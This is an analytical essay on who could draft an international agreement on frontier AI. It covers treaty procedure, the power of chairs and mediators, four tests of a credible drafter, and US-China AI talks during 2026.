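# Who could draft an international AI agreement: states, institutions and expert bodies

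## What drafting a treaty involves, and what an AI agreement might contain

A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. States have made treaties on nuclear weapons, climate change and the high seas. No treaty limits frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), and nobody is negotiating one. During 2026, heads of government, scientists and the chief executives of some leading AI companies all called for international rules of some kind, and a few governments offered to lead the work.

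Any international AI agreement needs a drafter, meaning a state, group or body that writes the text negotiations start from or decides what goes into it. The job matters because delegations mostly argue about the words in front of them. Adding a sentence to a draft is harder than leaving one in, because it takes allies.

### From proposal to legal force

A treaty starts with a proposal from a state, known as the sponsor. On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly that states should explore a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, as Garekar reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026). Days earlier a group of mostly European leaders had asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" for AI in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the Finnish presidency.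 Asking states to "explore" an idea is among the weakest requests a diplomat can make. At this stage a sponsor has full control over the wording of its proposal but none over what other states do with it.

Before negotiations can begin within an organisation such as the UN, its member states normally have to agree a mandate, a formal decision that authorises a body to negotiate or draft on a specified subject. The mandate fixes the scope of the talks, though it contains no treaty language. If states authorise talks on civilian AI, for instance, a clause on military systems is out of scope from the start.

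Sponsors usually write the draft decision too, which makes other states wary of it. In November 2026 Russia introduced a resolution on AI governance in a committee of the General Assembly, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*. The text affirmed the UN's role in convening countries to discuss non-military uses of AI, and dealt with support for an existing scientific panel and discussion forum. The EU still complained that it sought to influence a separate UN process before substantive discussions had begun. Canada called its own objections mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the resolution, but its prime minister is listed first among the signatories of the September call, so the country is hardly opposed to governing AI. A resolution to launch treaty talks would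 probably have a harder time than this one, which was about discussion.

Who writes the first full draft varies. The sponsor may arrive with one, or delegations may ask the chair or a group of experts to prepare it. Three other actors have a hand in it:

- The convenor brings the parties together and sets the agenda. It may never write a line, and still shape the draft through its choice of guests and topics.
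- The secretariat is the staff that services the talks. It shares responsibility for running them with the presiding officers, as *Presiding Officers*, a chapter of a book on global negotiations, explains, and it often does the typing. Its influence is real but quiet, since it has no position of its own to defend.
- Technical advisers have no vote. But when delegations cannot judge for themselves whether a threshold is sensible, they tend to take the adviser's number, and a treaty on AI could turn on two or three such numbers.

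Once delegations have proposed rival wordings, the chair, who presides over the talks, can issue a compilation or go further and issue a chair's text. InforMEA's *Chair's compilation*, an entry in a UN glossary for environmental negotiators, defines a compilation as a text that lays out the delegations' own proposals. The United Nations' *Substantive Role of the Chair*, a guide for chairs, describes a chair's text as the chair's own proposal, based on an assessment of what the conference may accept after the debate and private consultations. According to the guide, deciding whether to issue one calls for careful judgment. A chair's text gives the chair more power over a treaty's wording than any other individual has, but delegations can refuse to work from it.

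Chairs can also steer negotiations without drafting text. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who study multilateral negotiations, say a chair's functions can include controlling procedure, managing the agenda, brokering agreement and representing the negotiations externally. They note that a chair may be one of the negotiating parties or an outsider with no direct stake. Veit Koester, who chaired the talks on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, thought the role could range from "spiritual adviser" to "dictator".

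States know that the chair of a treaty negotiation matters, and they fight over the post. In the UN committee on a plastics treaty, delegates could not agree on a chair by acclamation and elected Julio Cordano of Chile after two rounds of secret voting, as reported by IISD, a research institute that covers environmental talks. In April 2026 Cordano wrote to delegations with his objectives for the next session and his criteria for the order of topics, according to IISD's *Plastic Pollution INC Chair Outlines Methodology to Make Progress*. Those choices determine which disputes get time.

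A chair who misjudges what participants will accept can lose their trust. During UN talks on a treaty about corporate human rights abuses, the campaign group Corporate Accountability accused the chair of advancing a proposal that echoed EU, US and industry positions (*Hijack of human rights treaty averted*, 2023). The group had taken a side in the dispute, so its press release is poor evidence that the chair was biased, but decent evidence of how a chair's text looks to people who dislike it.

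Delegations then negotiate the text line by line, putting disputed words in square brackets. They draft it jointly, but states whose participation is essential to the treaty have more say. Negotiations can also fail. The plastics committee began work in the second half of 2022 and aimed to finish by the end of 2024, but had no agreed text by then.

If the talks succeed, the states adopt the treaty, a formal act that establishes its form and content. Adoption generally requires the consent of the states that took part, according to the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre. Adoption ends the drafting but does not yet bind any state. Each state must still consent to be bound through a concrete act, according to Norwich University's *Understanding International Law*. This act is usually ratification, which in many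 countries requires a vote in parliament. Legislators can then reject the treaty or, where its terms allow, attach reservations, but they cannot rewrite it.

The last step is entry into force, which happens once the treaty's own conditions are met, typically a minimum number of ratifications. This can take years. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, states adopted the agreement on marine life in the high seas on 19 June 2023 and met its conditions on 19 September 2025, and it took effect on 17 January 2026, about two years and seven months after adoption. A technical threshold written into the main articles of an AI treaty might be out of date by the time the treaty takes effect, which is a good reason to put such numbers in an annex that experts can revise.

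### Jobs that look like drafting

Governments often announce roles that look like leadership of a treaty but give them little control over its text. Hosting the negotiations is the usual example. A host provides the venue, visas and goodwill, but gains a say over the text only if it also presides. Countries sometimes do both, as Denmark did in 2009 and Mexico did in 2010 at the annual UN climate conference.

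On 9 November 2026, six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration on AI safety, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a structured framework for cooperation, with common evaluation methods. Early signatures show who is willing to cooperate, but they give the signatories no authority to write rules for anyone else. A state can also bid to lead without signing early. Britain had not signed the September leaders' call when its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

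Yet another set of people would enforce the agreement. Balakrishnan suggested that AI may need an institution with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology. Inspectors at such an agency apply a text that states have already settled. Their ability to inspect doesn't entitle them to draft that text, but a sensible drafter would consult them early because they know which clauses are impossible to check.

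### Four kinds of agreement

"An AI treaty" could mean at least four quite different documents.

The smallest commitment an agreement might contain is **incident notification**, a promise to tell other governments when something goes badly wrong. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials proposed a notification system in September 2026 for AI incidents that threaten national security. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended their Washington summit that week without a formal AI agreement, though the two governments announced a communication channel and a dialogue on AI.

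The US and China used different terms when they announced a channel for warnings about AI, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House wrote of a channel for "SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". Neither sentence defines an incident. At the UN Security Council on 23 September, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). An agreement on such a channel may not need a full treaty, since states can also use lighter forms such as an exchange of notes or a memorandum of understanding, both listed in the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. The officials who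 would send and receive the warnings are the natural people to draft it, because the channel will work only if both sides agree on what to report.

**A short list of prohibitions.** Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the same Security Council meeting that countries could begin with narrow agreements that all of them can support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The more ambitious *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), by the civil society groups CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

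A ban on AI-assisted bioweapons concerns what people do with a model, and much of the language for it exists because states already outlaw the weapons themselves. A limit on self-improvement would regulate how a company does research, so drafters would have to define where ordinary programming with AI tools ends and prohibited self-improvement begins. Writing a list of prohibitions therefore requires arms-control lawyers to work with people who test frontier models. The testers become more important the more the list restricts capabilities rather than uses.

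The most demanding proposal is a **halt** to the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in most fields. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* describes a broader halt that would cover all frontier AI. Balakrishnan thinks it is too late for any halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

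The drafting problem is separate from that political one. A state that stops while its rival secretly continues makes itself worse off, so a halt needs thresholds that outsiders can verify. That requires drafters who understand chips, training runs and model testing, and who can get the states that have these to accept inspection. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on frontier development can be verified, reported and independently audited. Even if they are right about known developers, a halt must also catch undeclared projects, which seems considerably harder. Terminology is also a problem, because in the White House's current usage, a ban on "super intelligence" would read as a ban on AI.

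A **rights-based convention** would aim to protect people from harmful uses of AI, such as discrimination or unlawful surveillance, whether or not a frontier model is involved. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has already produced a Framework Convention of this type. Human-rights lawyers are the obvious drafters because the obligations depend on rights and court decisions that long predate AI.

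Singapore's idea has a confusingly similar name. A framework convention is a broad treaty that sets out principles and creates institutions, as the UN's climate convention does, and it can cover almost any subject. Balakrishnan's would cover safeguards: testing before deployment, clear limits on autonomous systems and ways to intervene when they go wrong. It would therefore take the form of the fourth kind but require much of the technical expertise of the second.

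For now, the smallest of the four looks the most attainable. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026, Trump vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, as Castillo and Kurtenbach reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi agreed on basic safety limits the same day, but a single financial-news site is weak evidence for such a large deal. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards the larger agreements may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, there is a case for drafting early, since governments in a hurry are likely to use whatever text already exists.

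### From Bletchley to December 2026

- **November 2023:** The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI, at a summit in Britain, as Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues recount in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).
- **14 May 2024:** American and Chinese officials hold their first intergovernmental talks on AI in Geneva and decide nothing concrete, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).
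- **May 2024:** AI companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a second summit, in Seoul.
- **February 2025:** France hosts the next summit in Paris.
- **September 2025:** Campaigners launch the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly.
- **February 2026:** India hosts the summit in New Delhi.
- **May 2026:** Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as aisafetychina reported in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.
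- **July 2026:** The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for discussion, meets for the first time in Geneva.
- **21–22 September 2026:** Leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission publish their call for control of frontier AI.
- **25–26 September 2026:** Washington and Beijing announce a channel for AI incidents.
- **26 September 2026:** Singapore raises the idea of a UN framework convention.
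- **9 November 2026:** Six governments sign the Paris declaration with companies and civil society groups.
- **25 November 2026:** A UN committee approves the Russian resolution, which backs further discussion.
- **Early December 2026:** No body has a mandate to negotiate a treaty on frontier AI.

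## Four tests of a credible drafter

No mandate is in place, so no drafter has been chosen, and the candidates have very different things to offer. In 1991 the political scientist Oran Young distinguished three kinds of leadership in the making of international institutions. Structural leaders turn power into bargaining leverage, entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to frame issues and put deals together, and intellectual leaders supply the ideas. Young thought much of the work happened through interaction among the three, so he probably would not have expected one candidate to do everything.

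A government choosing a drafter has to decide whether it would negotiate from that body's text. Four properties bear on the decision: technical capacity, legitimacy, neutrality and access. Each resembles a more familiar property that a candidate may have instead, and the two are easy to confuse.

### What the tests measure

Technical capacity is the ability to write provisions on AI that inspectors can measure and check, and that experts can keep up to date. A ban on "dangerously powerful training runs" would fail this test because no inspector could tell which runs it covers. A clause would pass if it set a limit on computing power, explained how developers must count it, and let experts revise the limit, regardless of whether the limit was well chosen.

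A state can understand frontier models without having a company that develops them, because it can hire people who have tested or built such models. Having a developer doesn't guarantee that understanding, since the people who train the models mostly work for companies and the country's foreign ministry may know little about what they do. The limited evidence on mediation also suggests that knowledge matters. Wiegand, Rowland-Carlin and Keels argue in *Third-party knowledge and success in civil war mediation* that experienced diplomats who know the country and the combatants well are more effective mediators, although setting a threshold for training runs takes a different kind of knowledge. Having a developer does help with access. Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's permission, and a drafter that companies refused to work with would be writing limits for systems it had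 never seen.

Legitimacy is acceptance by the affected states that a body has the right to propose rules for them. It differs from popularity, which depends on whether governments like the drafter's proposals. A government that dislikes a proposal will argue about the clause if it considers the drafter legitimate, but may refuse to work from the text at all if it doesn't. Scharpf (1998) makes a similar point about democratic states in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, where a legitimating argument has to establish a duty to obey decisions even when they go against a person's preferences. He finds two such arguments in Lincoln's Gettysburg Address. "Government by the people" is input legitimacy, which requires that decisions come from the people they bind. "Government for the people" is output legitimacy, which requires that decisions serve those people's common interest and solve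 problems they could not solve on their own.

For treaties, input legitimacy favours a body in which every state has a seat, while output legitimacy favours whoever would write rules that work, and these can be different bodies. Scharpf rates consensus very highly on input legitimacy, since nobody who agreed to a rule can complain about it, but warns that seeking consensus may block any effective solution when preferences conflict. Majority voting gets more done, but he thinks it requires a shared identity among the voters, which UN members seem unlikely to have.

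Leaving states out also has a drawback. Scharpf gives the example of the German central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France, where nobody had authorised them. If the United States and China wrote the rules on AI by themselves, most of the world would be in the same position as the French, even if the rules were good.

In later work Scharpf calls legitimacy relational rather than a fixed feature of an institution. *Constructing the Legitimacy of Mediators* (Stroup 2026) takes the same view of mediators in armed conflicts, who build legitimacy in specific relationships and need it to secure access. A hundred governments can therefore see a body as a legitimate drafter while the two that matter most for frontier AI see it as overstepping.

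A neutral drafter has no stake that would make one side expect the text to favour the other. It may still badly want a treaty, and a drafter that didn't care would be unlikely to put in years of work. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, more precisely defines an unbiased mediator as one that does not mind which of two settlements the parties choose when they rank them in opposite orders. Such a mediator can prefer either settlement to none, and that preference causes problems.

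Access is the ability to reach and be heard by decision-makers in Washington, Beijing and the leading AI companies. An alliance with one government helps a state reach it but can make the other less willing to listen. Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, tried to mediate between Britain and Argentina after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982. According to Kydd, Haig's long association with British officials helped him judge what Britain would do, but also gave him a sympathy for Britain that made him useless to the Argentines as a mediator. Kydd suspects that good mediators are rare because the contacts that teach a mediator about one side tend to produce sympathy for it. A state such as Singapore, which talks to both capitals and is a treaty ally of neither, may have better access than a state much closer to one of them.

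### Why states hand power to a chair

Governments guard their control over negotiations, yet they routinely give some of it to a chair. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, explains that they do this to solve three problems. The first is that agendas get overcrowded, or every proposal loses to some other proposal because coalitions shift with each aspect of the issue. The second is that states hide what they would accept, so talks can collapse even when there is a deal they would all prefer to no deal. The third is that a group of states bargaining with outsiders needs someone to speak for it.

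For drafting, the chair's work as a broker matters most. Delegations tell the chair their limits in private, and the chair's text draws on what they said. In Tallberg's theory, this private knowledge also lets the chair steer the talks towards the deal it likes best if several would satisfy everyone.

How far a chair can steer the outcome depends on the voting rule. Under consensus, the chair needs every party's agreement and so has few possible deals to choose from. Majority voting allows more. A government with a veto therefore has less reason to fear a biased chair than one that others can outvote. States can also protect themselves by electing a chair from a state whose views on the subject are near the middle or weakly held, which helps small states get the job, or by appointing co-chairs who watch each other.

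Tallberg's article is theoretical (he tests the theory elsewhere, mainly on the European Union), and he also sketches a rival account, in which chairs have influence because delegates regard their authority as legitimate and expect them to be impartial. A chair who violates that expectation loses the influence. *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (Walker and Biedenkopf, 2020) offers some support for this account from climate talks, where negotiators give up some control over the process if they trust the chair's ability and believe the chair is honest and working for all of them. The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, since delegations are unlikely to confide in a chair they expect to exploit them.

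### When bias helps

Kydd argues that neutrality is a handicap in one particular task, which is persuading a government that the other side will not give way.

Suppose a government thinks it 30% likely that its rival would abandon the talks sooner than accept a clause on inspections. A mediator who wants only a deal says "the other side will not yield", hoping the government will drop the clause. She would say the same if the rival were bluffing, because a concession makes a deal more likely in either case. Bayes' rule gives the listener's new estimate, which is the chance of hearing a true warning divided by the chance of hearing any warning:

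0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3

The listener has learned nothing. Now take a mediator who wants the inspections clause as much as the listener does. She would hate to see it given up for nothing, so she gives the warning only when it is true:

0.3 × 1 ÷ (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0) = 1

The same words now raise the listener's estimate from 30% to 100%. If the speaker's information is right only 80% of the time, an honest warning still raises the estimate to 63%, and an honest report that the rival will yield lowers it to about 10%.

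Kydd's cases fit this. Haig sent an envoy to tell the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri answered, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." The warning was true, but it came from a man who sympathised with Britain. In 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade, and the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic then accepted NATO's terms. Russian officials had told Milosevic to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and Kydd thinks he believed them because Russia was on his side. Two cases prove little, and Kydd cites a counterargument that Russia no longer sided with Milosevic by then and that the invasion threat was unimportant.

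A mediator's bias is useful only within a range, and Kydd's appendix gives formulas for its upper and lower limits. In his example, the listener holds 60% of a disputed prize and would win a conflict 40% of the time. Conflict would do the rival damage worth anywhere from zero to 40% of the prize, and the mediator's information about that damage is wrong 40% of the time. The listener and the mediator would each suffer damage worth 30% of the prize. A mediator with evidence that the rival is weak faces a 20% risk of conflict if she reports it and about 3% if she lies, so she is strongly tempted to lie.

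A mediator scores 0 if she has no stake in who gets what, and 1 if she values the prize as much as the listener does. Under the formulas, only a mediator who scores between about 0.78 and 1.38 will tell the truth whatever her evidence, so mild sympathy is not enough. Above the upper limit, she dislikes concessions so much that she would hide a real danger from the listener, which Kydd calls being "more royalist than the king".

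Both limits are proportional to the mediator's loss if the talks fail, so they shrink to zero as that loss does. A mediator who didn't care whether the talks succeeded could therefore be both neutral and believable. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, note the same exception in their own model. A neutral mediator loses credibility by wanting a deal too much. This is a reason to worry about using a summit host as a go-between, since hosts generally want something to announce.

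Kydd's argument assumes that the mediator can only talk, not bribe or threaten, and that the listener knows the mediator's preferences. It also assumes that the mediator loses something if bargaining fails and has some information about the rival that the listener lacks. Kydd says that he models only one role, and that real mediators also make proposals and shape agendas. Drafting a treaty is closer to these other roles, so his result does not justify choosing a biased drafter.

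Fey and Ramsay conclude that a mediator who only passes information between the parties can change the outcome only if she has her own source, whether or not she is biased. If she knows only what the parties tell her, they have the same reasons to bluff to her as to each other. In their simplest example, a weak state that admits its weakness gets a share of the prize 40 percentage points smaller than if it had bluffed. The parties therefore lie to a mediator whose reports would be believed. They may tell the truth to one nobody would believe, but she can't use it. When Fey and Ramsay reanalysed a dataset of 688 disputes between states, they found that passing information without an independent source had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

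Their model of success is Robert Gates, the American envoy who met Indian and Pakistani leaders during the 1990 crisis and showed both sides US intelligence and war-gaming on what a war would bring. In AI talks, a go-between with its own test results on whether a verification method works would be in a similar position, which is a reason to want technical capacity even in a go-between that drafts nothing. Learning independently how far a government will go before it walks out is much harder. Kydd thinks a go-between can learn this from intelligence services and conversations with third parties, but Fey and Ramsay doubt that anyone can learn a government's resolve except from that government.

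If they are right, Tallberg's picture of delegations confiding in a chair looks too optimistic, though it is probably partly right. Kydd notes that cheap talk works well where the parties' interests coincide, and states differ in how much they care about each of a treaty's many clauses. A delegation gains by telling the chair which clauses it would trade for which others, even if it still exaggerates its readiness to leave.

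Other scholars dispute the value of bias. Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, argues that biased mediators are relatively ineffective, and adds that the mediators most likely to succeed tend not to volunteer. If so, past mediations are a skewed sample, and counting their successes is a poor way to judge whether bias helps. Menninga (2024), in *Bias and balance in civil war mediation*, suggests a way to avoid choosing between biased and neutral mediation. In civil wars between 1989 and 2005, mediation teams that included a friend of each side were more likely to get an agreement, though only when the team was small. For AI, that would mean one go-between whom Washington believes and another whom Beijing believes, with someone else writing the draft.

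### Combining the tests

People who agree on how well each candidate does on each test can still rank the candidates differently. The following example scores three hypothetical drafters out of ten on each test.

| Drafter | Capacity | Legitimacy | Neutrality | Access | Sum | Weakest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 24 | 3 |
| Y | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 22 | 5 |
| Z | 2 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 23 | 2 |

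X is expert and well connected, but few states trust it. Z has their trust but understands little about AI and struggles to get a meeting in either capital. Y is middling at everything. X ranks first if the scores are added up, but Y does if each drafter is judged by its weakest score.

The ranking by sum is also fragile. If legitimacy and neutrality count just 10% more than the other two tests, Z overtakes X by 24.8 to 24.6. Y cannot come first under any set of weights. The average of X's and Z's scores is 5.5, 6, 6 and 6, which is at least as good as Y on every test, so either X or Z always beats it. Anyone who favours Y, the all-rounder, has to believe that a bad enough failing on one test disqualifies a drafter whatever its strengths.

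That belief seems roughly right for a treaty that needs both superpowers, because either can stay out and a drafter's expertise doesn't help if one of them refuses to read the text. But a low score does not disqualify a drafter for every job. A channel for incident warnings between two governments hardly needs the approval of the other UN members, so X's 3 for legitimacy may be harmless there. A rights-based convention needs wide acceptance but could begin without either superpower, so Z's poor access would matter less.

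The ranking changes again if drafters can share the work. X could write the technical provisions and carry messages to the capitals, while Z convenes the talks and presides. If each does only what it is good at, the pair scores 9 on all four tests and, under either rule, beats every candidate working alone.

That condition fails when the work can't be divided between X and Z. A limit on computing power is partly a technical matter, but it also decides whose companies have to stop, so other states may suspect X's number even if Z chairs fairly. On such a clause, the pair's neutrality score is only X's 3. Z could insist on rewriting the number, but then the pair's capacity score on that clause drops to Z's 2. Z can avoid both problems if it knows enough to question X's work or has advisers who do, so a chair with a capacity of 5 is much more useful than one with a 2.

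It also fails when strengths don't transfer. Officials who take X's calls don't have to take Z's, and if X carries every message, Z learns about Washington and Beijing only what X chooses to pass on. The partners may also work badly together. Menninga lists mixed messages, buck-passing and disputants who shop around for the forum that suits them among the standard problems of mediation by several parties. In Burundi, many mediators failed to coordinate, sent the two sides different signals and undermined the peace process. Joint work is possible, since the United States, Russia and Portugal worked alongside the UN in Angola and brokered the Lusaka Protocol. But far more bodies now want a part in governing AI than the three governments and UN envoy involved there.

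## The United States and China as leaders or joint authors

China wants a leading part in writing global rules for AI, while the United States currently says it does not want global rules at all. An American refusal would do a treaty the most damage, because the United States has more computing power and the strongest AI companies.

### China as sole author

China's main initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which would likely have its headquarters in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in that city on 26 July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it again at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. Chinese officials invited other governments to join. They said the organisation would promote joint innovation, help developing countries that lack computing power and skills, and bring national AI strategies, rules and standards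 closer together.

The last of these jobs could in principle grow into treaty drafting. But the 2025 proposal gave WAICO no power to inspect data centres, penalise members or make binding rules. In early December 2026, WAICO still had no mandate to negotiate limits on frontier AI.

On the day Li proposed WAICO, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Most of its thirteen points are about spreading the technology, through infrastructure, data, energy supply, common standards and training for poorer countries. The point on safety calls for risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, and for governments to share information on threats and respond to emergencies. A drafter could use these as chapter headings, but would still have to do nearly all of the hard drafting, because the plan contains no thresholds or definitions.

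China would do well on some of the tests for a drafter. It has companies that train advanced models, and a plan built around access to technology appeals to governments that fear being left out, which helps with legitimacy. But it fails on neutrality, at least in American eyes, and even a Chinese draft with ordinary clauses would meet opposition in Washington.

American officials could believe that Xi is sincere about safety and still conclude that his proposals would burden China less than the United States. Many developing countries would welcome a promise that every member may obtain AI technology without discrimination, but US controls on chip exports would violate it. A clause protecting the free release of models would also help Chinese companies. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source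 AI. Even a plain limit on the largest training runs would look self-serving, because the country that is behind gains when the leader has to slow down.

### The United States as sole author

The US State Department launched Pax Silica, an international grouping, in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and models, rather than to restrain AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, which is not legally binding, and India followed in February 2026. China is not a member, and reducing dependence on it is a major aim of the grouping.

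Pax Silica would be very important to a treaty that limited computing power, because its members make many of the chips, and much of the chipmaking equipment, that a developer would need to break the limit. They could help enforce it by agreeing to withhold these from violators. But a text from this group would look to Beijing like the existing export controls rewritten as international law. A Chinese negotiator would ask whether the members also meant to limit their own training runs, and so far they have shown no sign of it.

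The larger obstacle is that the US government doesn't want to lead or co-write an agreement. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Trump repeated the rejection at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, vowing to oppose "globalist" regulation. According to BigGo Finance, he also said he opposed and would not allow strong rules meant to "control and suppress" the technology. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned of harm to innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

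The two American objections have different implications for drafting. Kratsios objected to who would make the rules, so a text that Washington wrote with Beijing, outside any international body, could satisfy him. Trump objected in Shenzhen to strong rules as such, whoever writes them. His objection is compatible with a hotline, and perhaps with a few prohibitions that cost American companies nothing.

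### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The first meeting, in Beijing, produced warm language and the promise of a dialogue on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May said that the two countries should build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". According to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026), the two sides discussed guardrails for AI but signed nothing.

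The United States made the first concrete proposal on 20 September, when its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, suggested an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The talks did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

China's commerce ministry described that round of talks as the first China-US dialogue on AI held within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, in a different format. This time they discussed it alongside tariffs and the plans for a trade council. This gives AI regular attention from powerful people, which arms-control officials often struggle to get. But because the talks are economic,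 the lead negotiators are finance and commerce officials, who would need a lot of help to write a clause on training runs. Either side could also trade away a safety provision for lower tariffs.

On the morning of his White House meeting with Xi on 24 September, Trump said that he wanted to leave super intelligence, his term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that this "is China's position also". Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes both remarks. At the meeting, however, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Perhaps Trump meant only that neither side would sign anything that week. Still, his account of China's position was at best incomplete, so there is reason to be cautious about later American accounts of what China has agreed to.

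#### Two texts for one dialogue

Each government then published its own version of the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| Point | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| What the two sides did | "established" it | agreed on its "establishment" |
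| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Alerts | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

Most of these differences are harmless. An exchange in October would have met the American date but not the Chinese one, and neither side would quarrel over that. The difference over what to call AI is more awkward. The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the State Council's text, published a day later, doesn't use the term.

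The difference between "SI" and "AI" hardly matters in a press release, since everyone knows which dialogue is meant, but it could matter a lot in a treaty. Treaties between the two countries normally have equally authoritative English and Chinese versions, and international law presumes that a term means the same thing in both. Superintelligence (SI) in the researchers' stricter sense may not exist yet, so if one version said "SI" and the other "AI", a future American government could argue that its duty to report incidents had not yet begun. A definition at the start of the treaty would fix this, if the two sides could agree on one.

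#### The Shenzhen summit

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries.

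At the summit on 19 November, both presidents spoke warmly of their relationship, but disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most substantial result on AI came out the next day, in a television interview with Bessent. He said that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at enough length to show that he described the agreement in three ways, each of which would make a different treaty clause:

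- Humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Read literally, this covers a drone choosing its route and a missile-defence system that has seconds to fire.
- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". The drone's route is now out of scope, and somebody has to define "major".
- No major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". A commander could approve the launch and let software pick every target after that.

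A drafter would have to choose among these versions, and each would change what armed forces may do. Bessent was talking to a business channel, so it would be unfair to hold him to his exact words.

In November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden reached a much narrower agreement, affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments said so in their own summaries of the meeting. That agreement covers a single decision, which is easy to recognise and extremely rare. The 2026 understanding covers far more, and its details come from one side. It is plausible that China agreed, since Xi has called publicly for human control of AI. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that by 28 November neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

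The evidence is weaker that the two presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance takes the phrase from an NBC interview in which Trump said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails," and then, "we didn't get into the definition." So the best source for the deal is Trump himself, and he described only a shared opinion, speaking for China as he had in September. Until Beijing confirms some content, it seems wrong to count the guardrails as an agreement.

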